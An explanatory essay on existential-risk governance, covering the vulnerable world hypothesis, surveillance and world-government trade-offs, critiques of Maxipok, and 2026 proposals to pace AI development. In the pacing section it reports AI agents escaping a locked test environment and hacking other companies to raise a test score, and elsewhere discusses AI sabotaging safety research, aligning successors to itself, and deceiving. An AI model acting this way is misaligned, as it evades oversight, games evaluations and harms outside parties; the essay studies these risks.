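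Changing motives helps little against a Type 1 vulnerability, because nobody knows how few malicious people would be enough. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people, would use such a weapon, and that devastating civilisation would take between 8 and 8,000 of them, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving that 8,000 would then lower the chance of devastation by only about 10 percent. Bostrom suggests a reduction of 5 or 10 percent for similar reasons. Motives matter more when the danger comes from a few governments. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less worrying if the nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

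That leaves policing and governance. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software scans the feeds and flags suspicious activity for officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. If this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 percent of world output.

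Domestic policing can't stop a government from attacking another country, and it may even help governments wage war. Global governance is the remedy for such attacks. An authority that could enforce its decisions would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, then inspect each state to check that it had. A pathogen that kills billions would require both policing and global governance, because one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom thinks the two together would stabilise most vulnerabilities.

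Bostrom doubts that people would have time to build any of this after a black ball appeared. A blogger might explain how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, leaving hours or days to react, while a reliable monitoring system would take years to build. Agreements between states often take even longer. The Cold War powers feared annihilation and spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, yet achieved only limited disarmament. The Montreal Protocol, which successfully addressed ozone depletion, is a more encouraging precedent, but it dealt with a much easier problem.

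Bostrom argues that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, but he does not say whether that reason outweighs the objections, and he does not conclude that the world should build the Panopticon. The strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His more immediate suggestions are modest. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous material, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that customers wouldn't need their own synthesis machines.

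### Freedom and the power to destroy

The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer reached a similar problem from the opposite political starting point. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) observes that technologies tend to become more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can turn almost any of them to harm. A jet aircraft carries hundreds of passengers quickly because it holds a great deal of energy, which terrorists used as a weapon in 2001. If these trends continue long enough, a single person will be able to destroy everyone cheaply and easily. Huemer thinks someone then would, because people are so varied.

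Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose each of 8 billion people could destroy the world and had a one-in-a-billion chance of trying in any given year. On average, eight would try each year, and the chance that nobody did would be about 1 in 3,000. For a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, each person's yearly chance of trying would have to be below about one in 7.6 trillion. When a commenter suggested improving people through genes or culture, Huemer replied that both already make suicide and murder rare, but not nearly rare enough.

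Huemer considers three solutions. Governments could tightly control the most dangerous technologies, but they might not foresee which ones will be most dangerous. People could build defences, but destroying things is usually easier than protecting them. In the Cold War, for instance, adding missiles cost less than building a system to shoot them down. The third solution is to monitor everyone at all times, including government officials. Huemer strongly dislikes this solution and ends the essay by asking readers for a better one.

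The same arithmetic is a problem for surveillance. If eight people a year try to destroy the world and the police stop 99 percent of them, humanity has about a 1 in 3,100 chance of surviving a century. If they stop 99.9 percent, the chance is 45 percent, and if they stop 99.99 percent, it is 92 percent. Even at 99.99 percent, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is only about 1 in 3,000. No police force has come close to that record against any crime. In Huemer's world, surveillance alone would therefore only postpone catastrophe, and lasting safety would also require making successful attacks less deadly.

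Huemer's conclusion depends on defence staying weaker than attack for every kind of weapon. The missile example fits nuclear war, where nobody has found a cheap defence. Disease may be different, since clean air and fast vaccines could work against many pathogens, and Shulman expects such protection to become cheap. Bostrom himself notes that a vulnerability closes once people can afford to protect themselves against it. How long the world would need strong control depends on how soon protection becomes affordable, if it ever does.

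### Tyranny and a single point of failure

Permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so strong control has to remove more risk than it adds. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the world is vulnerable in the strict sense, meaning that it would certainly suffer an existential catastrophe without strong control, and that control would work perfectly. Control would then be worth having only if it added less than a 20 percent chance of permanent tyranny.

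The chance of tyranny grows for as long as the system exists, because each generation brings new rulers who might misuse it. If the yearly chance that someone permanently captures the system is 0.1 percent, the cumulative chance passes 20 percent after about 220 years and reaches 63 percent after a thousand. In terms of state risk, strong control replaces one dangerous condition with another. It can bring existential security only if the yearly risk of capture keeps falling, or if people can dismantle the system once they have better defences.

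Bostrom recognises the danger and calls a system that is built but left switched off "turnkey totalitarianism". One of his replies is that several independent groups could each hold part of the key and release only the information an investigation needs. Another is that a careful project in calm times might pre-empt a worse one that frightened governments would launch after an attack, and so could lower the total risk of tyranny. The second reply assumes that governments would build such a system anyway, which is plausible after a city has been destroyed but much less certain before.

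Bostrom also acknowledges that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a destructive ideology captured it, no rival country would be left to show that people could live better. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a book chapter by Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann, adds that the greater the power on offer, the harder ruthless people will compete for it. Even good rulers could give in to threats. The chapter cites the economist Robin Hanson's warning that if a world government destroyed itself, it could destroy civilisation too. Trying to create one could also be dangerous, because a nuclear power that feared losing its independence might attack first.

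Having many independent governments lowers the risk of disasters that happen only if all of them fail, but raises the risk of disasters that any one of them can cause. Suppose ten independent countries each have a 10 percent chance of falling into permanent tyranny. The chance that all ten do is one in 10 billion, compared with 10 percent for a single world government that is no better than any of them. But if each country instead has a 1 percent chance of starting a war that kills everyone, the total risk is 9.6 percent with ten countries and 1 percent with a single government as careful as each of them.

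The disagreement therefore depends partly on which kind of failure is more likely. People have reason to want fewer independent actors if they fear engineered pandemics, and more if they fear dictatorship. The ten-country calculation overstates the benefit of independence, because tyrannies can copy one another's methods, conquer their neighbours and buy the same surveillance equipment.

### If the world is not vulnerable

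Strong global control would have most of its drawbacks even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, so it matters a great deal how likely the hypothesis is. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls a rough opposite the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that even with today's weak governance, humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own destruction almost inevitable.

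Never having encountered a black ball is weak evidence that the world is friendly. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics and chemistry, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would have no reason to expect one. But once they knew enough chemistry to make oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could start a fire that spread from grain to grain across the planet.

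Nielsen argues that scientists could discover something this easy and destructive even if nature hasn't, because random natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while scientists use what they understand to search in promising directions. These examples show that people can't rule out black balls, but they don't show that any exist on Earth, and Nielsen treats the question as unsettled.

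Nielsen long believed in a friendly world and in restricting only obviously harmful uses of science, but has begun to doubt that open basic research should continue forever without other limits. Nielsen thinks any replacement should keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions. One possibility is to tax technologies for the harm they do to others, so that companies profit more from protective inventions than from dangerous ones. The tax would do little to deter Huemer's lone destroyer, who isn't seeking profit, but it could slow the spread of the tools that person would need.

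### Watchers who watch each other

Some researchers think monitoring doesn't have to put anyone in charge. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann compare three kinds of monitoring. When a state watches its citizens, abuse tends to follow. When everyone can watch everyone, including officials, abuse is harder to hide but nobody has any privacy. They prefer a third kind, in which an automatic network collects encrypted information and reveals it to people only if it meets criteria that everyone agreed on in advance. Foresight Institute compares this to a dog that sniffs luggage and reacts to explosives but reveals nothing else about the bag.

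ThinThread, an American project started by William Binney, a senior official at the National Security Agency, came fairly close to this. It encrypted data about individuals, and analysts could unlock a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to link that person to a serious crime. The agency cancelled the project shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections. This suggests that solving the technical problem may be easier than persuading those in power to accept the limits.

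In the full proposal, which its supporters call a "multipolar active shield", the network would also act against threats, for example with robots. Many parties would each run a separate part of the network, monitor one another and jointly shut down any part that misbehaved. Anyone could inspect the design, and all parties would switch the network on at the same time.

The rule for approving action would involve a trade-off. Suppose five organisations run the shield, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt.

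| Who must approve an action | Chance that corrupt members can misuse the system | Chance that corrupt members can block a justified action |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring a majority makes both kinds of failure about twelve times less likely than relying on one organisation. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates misuse but often leaves the shield unable to act. These gains shrink quickly if the organisations aren't independent, for instance because one government can pressure all of them.

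Foresight Institute's chapter acknowledges several problems. Inspectors can look for nuclear weapons without much intrusion because ordinary people have no private reason to handle uranium, but detecting a dangerous pathogen could mean watching tiny quantities of material in small laboratories, and perhaps in homes. An encrypted system also hides its own leaks, so outsiders would struggle to confirm that nobody inside was reading the data. Whoever finished a shield first could also use it to take over instead of waiting for everyone else. The chapter offers no simple answer to this last problem and describes a great fear that the shield would itself be a permanent military takeover.

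The proposal is therefore closer to Bostrom's than its emphasis on decentralisation suggests. Both involve pervasive monitoring and fast enforcement, and Bostrom's idea of dividing the key among independent groups resembles a small version of the shield. The main difference is that a shield would never leave one authority with overwhelming force. That would make permanent tyranny less likely, but the shield relies on a balance of power that might not last. The proposal's own historical example, the European order that followed the Peace of Westphalia, lasted for centuries and then collapsed.

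Another decentralised approach tries to protect people without watching them. Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, links the shield proposal to the "d/acc" movement around the programmer Vitalik Buterin, which promotes defensive technologies that don't depend on central control. Buterin's progress report *d/acc* (2025) lists open-source vaccines that outsiders can verify and growing interest in healthy indoor air. Good ventilation can't be used to oppress people, and it is useful even if the world isn't vulnerable. But Nielsen points out that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has solved the problem that markets supply too little of such protection, because much of the benefit goes to people who haven't paid for it.

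### When a safer future is worth less

Control could also do damage well short of tyranny. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi make this central to their case against "Maxipok", Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance that humanity avoids existential catastrophe. They argue that the rule can recommend the worse of two options.

In one hypothetical example, terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. A world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and make society more authoritarian, which would lower the value of every later period by 5 percent.

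If a future without the world government is worth 1, its expected value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. With the world government it is 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. The paper's general formula splits the difference into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the value of the future if humanity avoids it, with a subscript b for carrying on as before and x for the action under consideration. The gain from the action is

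(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

Here the total is 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04. The extra safety adds 0.01 and the damage subtracts 0.05. Maxipok includes only the first term, so it favours the world government.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. Eliminating a risk is worth a permanent loss of 5 percent only if the risk is larger than 5 percent. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30, is below that threshold, but his estimate for total existential risk, 1 in 6, is above it. The example also counts risk only in this century, while the loss lasts forever. If the same 1 percent risk returned every century and the world government removed it each time, the future without a world government would be worth 0.951 after five centuries and 0.941 after six, compared with 0.95 under the world government, which would therefore be the better choice from the sixth century on.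 A permanent sacrifice is hard to justify if the danger is brief, but even a fairly large one may be worth making if the danger would otherwise last for many centuries.

Maxipok would be safe to follow if the future were almost certain to be either near-best or near-worthless, whatever people did. A 5 percent loss would then be very unlikely, and people could improve the future only by making near-worthless outcomes less likely. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and reject three arguments for it.

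Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best possible one. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what was morally valuable and not care, or refuse to listen to the arguments. A second argument is that value has an upper limit that any flourishing society would nearly reach. They answer that suffering seems to have no matching lower limit, so bad futures would still range from slightly bad to terrible. A third is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, which would make almost every other future close to worthless by comparison. They think nobody knows whether this is true.

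They also think Dichotomy would fail even if the best uses of resources were that much better. Different groups might divide up the planets and stars, and if the groups that used their share well held 60 percent of the resources, the future would have roughly 60 percent of its possible value. Uncertainty over the whole question also counts against Dichotomy, because mixing all-or-nothing theories with others generally leaves some chance of outcomes in between.

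A defender of Maxipok can reply that the most damaging lock-ins already count as existential catastrophes. *Beyond Existential Risk* agrees that an inescapable global totalitarian regime would be one. If the world government had more than a 1 percent chance of becoming such a regime, following Maxipok would mean voting against it. Bostrom also presented Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful when futures vary continuously in value.

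The reply narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. If only the loss of most of humanity's potential counts as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of 40 percent doesn't. Following maxipok would still mean accepting that loss to eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction, even though the future's expected value would fall from 99 to 60 percent of its potential. Smaller losses can also matter if they are likely. A 20 percent chance of losing 5 percent of the future's value is as bad in expectation as a 1 percent chance of extinction.

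How much this matters depends on whether partial losses would last. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. The main routes they describe are advanced AI that enforces laws indefinitely and the settlement of space, where the distances between stars may make each group's territory so easy to defend that the first division becomes permanent. Short-lived power could also matter if a dictator used ten secure years to find a way to rule for twenty more, and those twenty to become impossible to remove. These arguments are about technology that nobody has built, so the comparison with extinction is a judgement. If later generations could reverse the 5 percent loss, most of the objection to the world government would disappear.

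Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, stresses that none of this makes reducing existential risk less valuable in absolute terms. It proposes a broader category of "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. By that standard, founding a world government would be a grand challenge even if it posed no existential risk.

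### Who decides for humanity

The calculations so far assume that a world government would pursue the purpose its founders gave it. Hobson and Corry doubt this. They mainly criticise Sears's policy framework rather than Ord's idea of a low total risk, though they also criticise Bostrom. They draw on a theory from security studies in which leaders who present something as a threat to survival gain permission for measures that people would normally reject. If leaders present something as a threat to all of humanity, a global security elite could end up acting within the existing hierarchy of states, with powerful countries presenting their own interests as everyone's.

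Hobson and Corry think talk of risk makes the problem worse. A threat such as an approaching army is specific, and the emergency can end when the army goes home. A risk is only a possibility of future harm, so there is always more to guard against and no obvious moment to give up the special powers. They add that people have often committed violence in the name of humanity or civilisation, and have excluded some groups from both.

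One of Bostrom's examples fits this worry. He expects strong public support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter after attackers had destroyed a few great cities. He also notes that a single superpower able to impose its will on everyone would be adequate global governance as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned. He doesn't recommend either, but they show how much a government could justify if people accepted the hypothesis and set aside every other consideration.

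Hobson and Corry's argument casts doubt on any calculation that treats the chance of abuse as zero because the stated aim is to save everyone. But they don't estimate how likely such abuse is, and their argument doesn't show that the existential dangers are smaller than others believe. It also has less force against measures that need no emergency powers, such as the food reserves or air filters that would help in many disasters.

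### Safety without these costs

Measures that protect people without giving anyone power over them could avoid most of these harms. Ventilation, vaccines and secure food supplies come close to doing this. Where some control is unavoidable, it does less harm if it applies to a few dangerous materials and services instead of everyone's behaviour. For example, screening the orders that DNA manufacturers receive affects far fewer people than making everyone wear a camera.

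Stronger powers would need to be shared among several independent bodies and to lapse on a set date. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major international treaties should expire unless governments reauthorise them. Foresight Institute proposes putting recorders in armed drones and publishing the footage after a delay, perhaps twenty years at first, so that those who give the orders know the public will eventually see what they did.

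Expiry dates conflict with the aim of lasting safety. If governments must renew a treaty every twenty years and have a 95 percent chance of doing so each time, the treaty has about a 77 percent chance of surviving five renewals and a 60 percent chance of surviving ten. A treaty that nobody could repeal would avoid the risk of non-renewal, but any mistake in it would be permanent. Powers that expire unless renewed make most sense as a temporary measure while people develop defences that last without them.

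No known design would meet all these conditions if anyone could make a weapon at home that nobody could defend against. If such a weapon is possible, humanity may have to choose between severe control and a high risk of catastrophe. Humanity is less likely to face that choice if people can defend against more dangers before anyone discovers how to exploit them.

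## How does advanced AI change the choice?

Advanced AI could help people find new defences much faster, but it is also the largest single risk in Ord's table. Surviving a pandemic would do little to protect humanity from nuclear war, whereas many researchers expect that surviving the arrival of superintelligence would give humanity the means to keep every other risk low. The choice between aiming for lasting safety and reducing particular risks depends heavily on whether they are right.

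### Why AI might end the time of perils

Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence*. Whoever develops the first superintelligent system might gain such a large lead that nobody could resist them. They could then establish what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a world government, a dominant AI system or a set of effectively enforced global norms. It could solve the coordination problems that cause arms races, stop people from using newly invented weapons, and apply superintelligent research to natural dangers.

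On this argument, the order of inventions also matters. Superintelligence could help people control a later danger such as advanced nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer. Suppose each carries a 10 percent risk, but surviving superintelligence first would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1 percent. Humanity would then have about an 89 percent chance of surviving both if superintelligence comes first, and 81 percent if nanotechnology does.

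Shulman's version doesn't require a single authority. He says in the comments on *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* that a civilisation that gets through the transition to advanced AI will likely have developed the means to stabilise at minimal risk. The cheap defences and treaty-enforcing AI systems on his 2022 list could keep risk that low in a world with many governments.

Bostrom (2026) adds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that going without superintelligence isn't safe either. Existential risk from other sources seems likely to rise as other powerful technologies arrive. An aligned superintelligence could advise on the consequences of major decisions, help governments avoid war, and counter new biological weapons.

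These arguments make it plausible that survivors would have the means to achieve lasting safety. But the danger from AI itself would also have to end, and the people in control of AI would have to use it to keep humanity safe.

### One step or a series

Developers build AI in generations, and each new generation could fail in its own way, although the word "transition" suggests a single risky step. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, raises the concern that AI systems used in AI research could sabotage that research, or align the next model with themselves instead of with people. If so, success with one generation would not guarantee success with the next.

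If ten generations of AI systems each carry a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 40 percent, and if the generations continue forever, catastrophe is eventually certain. If each generation instead helps researchers halve the risk of the next, the total stays below 10 percent however many there are. The optimistic argument therefore holds only if safety keeps improving with each generation, faster than new systems create new dangers.

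AI could also increase other dangers before it reduces them. Bostrom warns that systems just short of general human ability could help people make deadlier pathogens, control vast swarms of drones or provoke a major war. Even if humanity solved alignment, it might not survive long enough to benefit.

### Aligned with whom?

An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants gives that owner more power, and different owners may want incompatible things. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI. If rival governments each had an aligned superintelligence, they might continue their arms race with better weapons.

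If alignment works perfectly but rivalry between AI owners carries a 0.1 percent yearly risk of a war that ends humanity, humanity has only an even chance of lasting 700 years. The step risk is gone, but a state risk remains, and it will eventually be fatal unless the owners reach a lasting agreement.

A single owner of advanced AI would remove the rivalry between owners but bring the dangers of concentrated power. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes a tyranny as well as a democratic world government. So for AI to end the time of perils, either its owners have to cooperate, or a single authority has to hold power and people have to remain able to correct it.

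### Speeding up the useful tools

People may not have to wait for superintelligence before AI helps. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose bringing forward AI applications that would help humanity get through the dangerous period. They describe three groups of tools:

- Epistemic tools would help people understand what is coming and what to do about it. Examples include AI forecasters, fact-checkers and systems that help with hard philosophical questions.
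- Coordination tools would help rivals reach agreements and keep them. An AI negotiator could search for terms that suit many parties, and an AI arms inspector could check compliance without leaking a country's secrets.
- Risk-targeted tools would work on particular dangers. They could automate research on AI safety, protect AI models from theft, or detect a new pathogen early enough to contain it.

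Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades, because companies will build most of the valuable ones soon after they become possible. But companies neglect some tools, especially those that are hard to imagine or sell. Building such a tool even months earlier could matter a great deal, because AI abilities may change greatly in that time and a defence could then arrive before the danger it counters.

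For example, suppose AI systems will be able to design dangerous pathogens 24 months from now, but AI-assisted screening that would catch orders for them won't be ready for 30 months. The world would be exposed for six months. If people could deliver the screening seven months sooner, it would be ready a month before AI systems could design the pathogens.

They could do this by collecting specialised training data and creating tests that developers can aim at, since AI progresses fastest on tasks where success is measurable. They could also build the extra software that a model needs for a particular job, or persuade companies to reserve computing power for safety work. Where the AI is already good enough, the obstacle may be a poor interface, or officials who don't yet trust the tool.

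Such work might speed up AI in general, but as with differential technology development, the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than how soon they arrive. If the screening project also brought dangerous pathogen design forward by two weeks, screening would still arrive two weeks before it. This argument is strongest for projects that add little to general AI ability, such as a trusted interface for inspectors, and weaker for new training methods that any developer could copy.

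Building helpful tools also has a practical advantage over trying to delay dangerous applications, because one group can usually build a tool alone, while delay often requires many competitors to agree. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that around 30 percent of people working on existential risk should already focus on helpful AI applications. This figure is a judgement that they don't derive from any estimate of how much risk the tools would remove.

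Some of these tools could do harm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power over everyone else. Tools that make promises binding could also make threats more credible, or commit humanity to choices before it is wise enough to make them.

The tools don't belong clearly to either route to safety. A forecasting system is a broad measure, but it could start reducing risk within a few years. A system for verifying treaties might help governments through the arrival of advanced AI and then monitor other weapons for as long as governments maintained it.

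### The pacing proposals of 2026

Pacing AI means controlling how fast its abilities advance. The idea gained support after an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company's AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

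A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". As Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They requested an international effort covering both technology and governance. Zvi Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

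The letter thus asked for a lasting capability rather than for time. If governments could reliably verify how fast other countries were developing AI, they could slow down each time a new generation looked dangerous. But the capability would reduce risk only if governments kept it working and were willing to use it.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models because these can deceive and act on their own. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment work.

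Amodei's November essay outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and wider pacing of the most advanced models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) explains that the government could block models it judged unsafe. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, an article in the Turkish business magazine Ekonomist, quotes Amodei as saying that a competent agency could extend this wait considerably.

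The waiting period provides extra time, as does Anthropic's decision to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Embedded evaluators and a power to block unsafe models could become lasting safeguards, because inspectors could examine each new generation of models. These safeguards would last only as long as the law stayed in force and the inspectors remained competent and independent.

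In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes independent audits but doubts that they would be effective from the start. He says it is hard to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He also reports that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent solution and have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. A ban could remove the danger from such AI for as long as every capable country enforced it, but humanity would have to manage other dangers without superintelligent help. If a worldwide ban had a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have only an even chance of lasting 34 years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian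 states would build the technology first.

Neither approach was law at the end of November 2026. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects AI legislation to have better prospects after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

### What a year of delay could buy

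Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models how much pacing could improve safety. The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. A laboratory divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control.

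The hazard rate at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S).

F is the ability of the best model, Ḟ is how fast that ability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly danger of operating a model of that ability. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger of each unit of further progress. Both hazards halve each time S rises by about 0.69.

Slowing down adds only state hazard, so a delay usually makes catastrophe more likely if nobody learns anything during it. In one of Gan's examples, a limit on capability research makes development take a year longer, which raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

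In the main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, with three-quarters of that risk in the last three months. A regulator wants to promise that the combined risk from three leading companies will never exceed about 5 percent a month, and that no level of AI ability will arrive more than a year late, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead.

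Under Gan's learn-first policy, the laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It puts the rest into safety, and customers receive nothing until the 30 months are over. Over five years, customers lose about 13 percent of the service's value.

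Whether the policy works depends on how much protection a given amount of safety research produces. In the scenario, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. The policy keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as that. The risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at this minimum and 2 percent at the scenario's productivity. If productivity might be below 57 percent of the scenario's value, no policy can guarantee both promises. Gan's results don't settle whether any policy can do so between 57 and 69 percent.

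(The 75 percent figure assumes the scenario's own productivity. At the lower productivity that gives the 8 percent figure, full speed would be even more dangerous.)

All these figures rest on judgement. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months and the 75 percent "for the sake of example", along with a guess that regulation could cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan calculated the productivity of safety research by assuming this regulation would act like a one-year pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of losing control. Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent for such a catastrophe. A lower starting risk would not change the 57 and 69 percent thresholds, because Gan tightens the monthly limit in proportion.

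Even the 8 percent result would use up about four-fifths of an all-time risk budget of 10 percent. Gan's model also makes the optimistic assumption that the danger from AI ends when the second milestone arrives, perhaps because an AI system still under control can help align its successors.

Suppose the final model stays in use and remains dangerous, ability stops rising, and safety research continues at its usual level with the minimum productivity. The state hazard then starts at about 2.5 percent a month and falls as knowledge grows. It adds up to a further 34 percent risk, raising the total from 8 to about 39 percent. Humanity could still survive permanently, because the hazard keeps falling, but it would be far from existential security.

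Gan also tests a rule similar to Amodei's waiting period but much stricter, which lets companies do capability research only with models from 21 months earlier. Across ten sets of assumptions about how safety research might work, the rule's effect ranges from raising risk by 12 points to lowering it by 36. Late delays work best if stronger models make safety research more productive or if danger continues after the second milestone.

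The AI Futures Project prefers to limit risk directly, for example to 1 percent per company per month as judged by independent assessors. It calls this limit enormously high, since US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It also acknowledges that a monthly limit might not give companies enough reason to do long-run safety research. A company could meet every monthly target without solving the next generation's problems.

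### How long to wait

Gan's policy starts with the learning because, in the main scenario, knowledge gained from early models protects people just as well from later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end and stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, the best time to start a one-year pause moves from the beginning to the tenth month.

Bostrom similarly expects the most useful safety research to come late. Once developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, they can test it directly instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years.

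But Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent. He compares the launch to risky surgery for someone with a fatal disease.

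Existential security requires a different comparison, because a person's death from old age doesn't end humanity's future. Suppose each year of safety work cuts the risk from launching superintelligence by a tenth. Someone who has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year and wants to live as long as possible should wait only while the launch risk is above about 20 percent. If the aim is humanity's survival, and other existential risks total 0.1 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk falls to about 1 percent. With a launch risk of 10 percent today, that person should therefore prefer to launch at once, even though waiting about 22 years would be better for humanity's survival.

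The second answer assumes that nobody else launches first and that other risks stay low in the meantime. If the world became much more dangerous during the wait, the best delay would be shorter. Bostrom defers a full analysis of the effects on future generations to later work, but notes that his earlier research found even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

A pause of this kind provides extra time, and the lasting safeguard would be the superintelligence that follows. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. For example, computing power could build up during the pause and make progress dangerously fast once development resumes. Safety tests help most if developers haven't fixed a launch date in advance, because they can then launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

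### When near-term work is the route to security

The two-period model from the comparison of near-term and long-term risk can make these disagreements concrete. Here the near-term danger is the arrival of advanced AI, and later failure covers every existential catastrophe after that, including wars between AI owners and permanent tyranny. The table shows how much humanity gains from halving either risk.

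| Risk from the arrival of AI | Chance of later failure if humanity survives it | Chance of avoiding both | Gain from halving the AI risk | Gain from halving later failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 88.2% | 4.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 10% | 20% | 72% | 4 points | 9 points |
| 10% | 80% | 18% | 1 point | 36 points |
| 75% | 20% | 20% | 30 points | 2.5 points |
| 75% | 80% | 5% | 7.5 points | 10 points |

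Work on AI safety is itself the route to existential security if the dangers of AI end soon after it arrives, AI makes strong defences cheap, and its owners cooperate or answer to some authority that people can correct. Later failure is then unlikely, as in the first row, and a safe transition to advanced AI achieves most of what a separate project for lasting safety would.

If the AI risk is only moderate, this belief has to be strong to justify putting near-term work first. With a 10 percent risk from AI and a 20 percent chance of later failure, survivors would probably be safe for good, yet halving the chance of later failure would be worth more than twice as much as halving the AI risk. With a 75 percent risk from AI and the same chance of later failure, halving the AI risk would be worth twelve times as much as halving the chance of later failure. So people who share Shulman's expectations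 about life after the transition can still disagree about priorities if they disagree about how dangerous the transition is.

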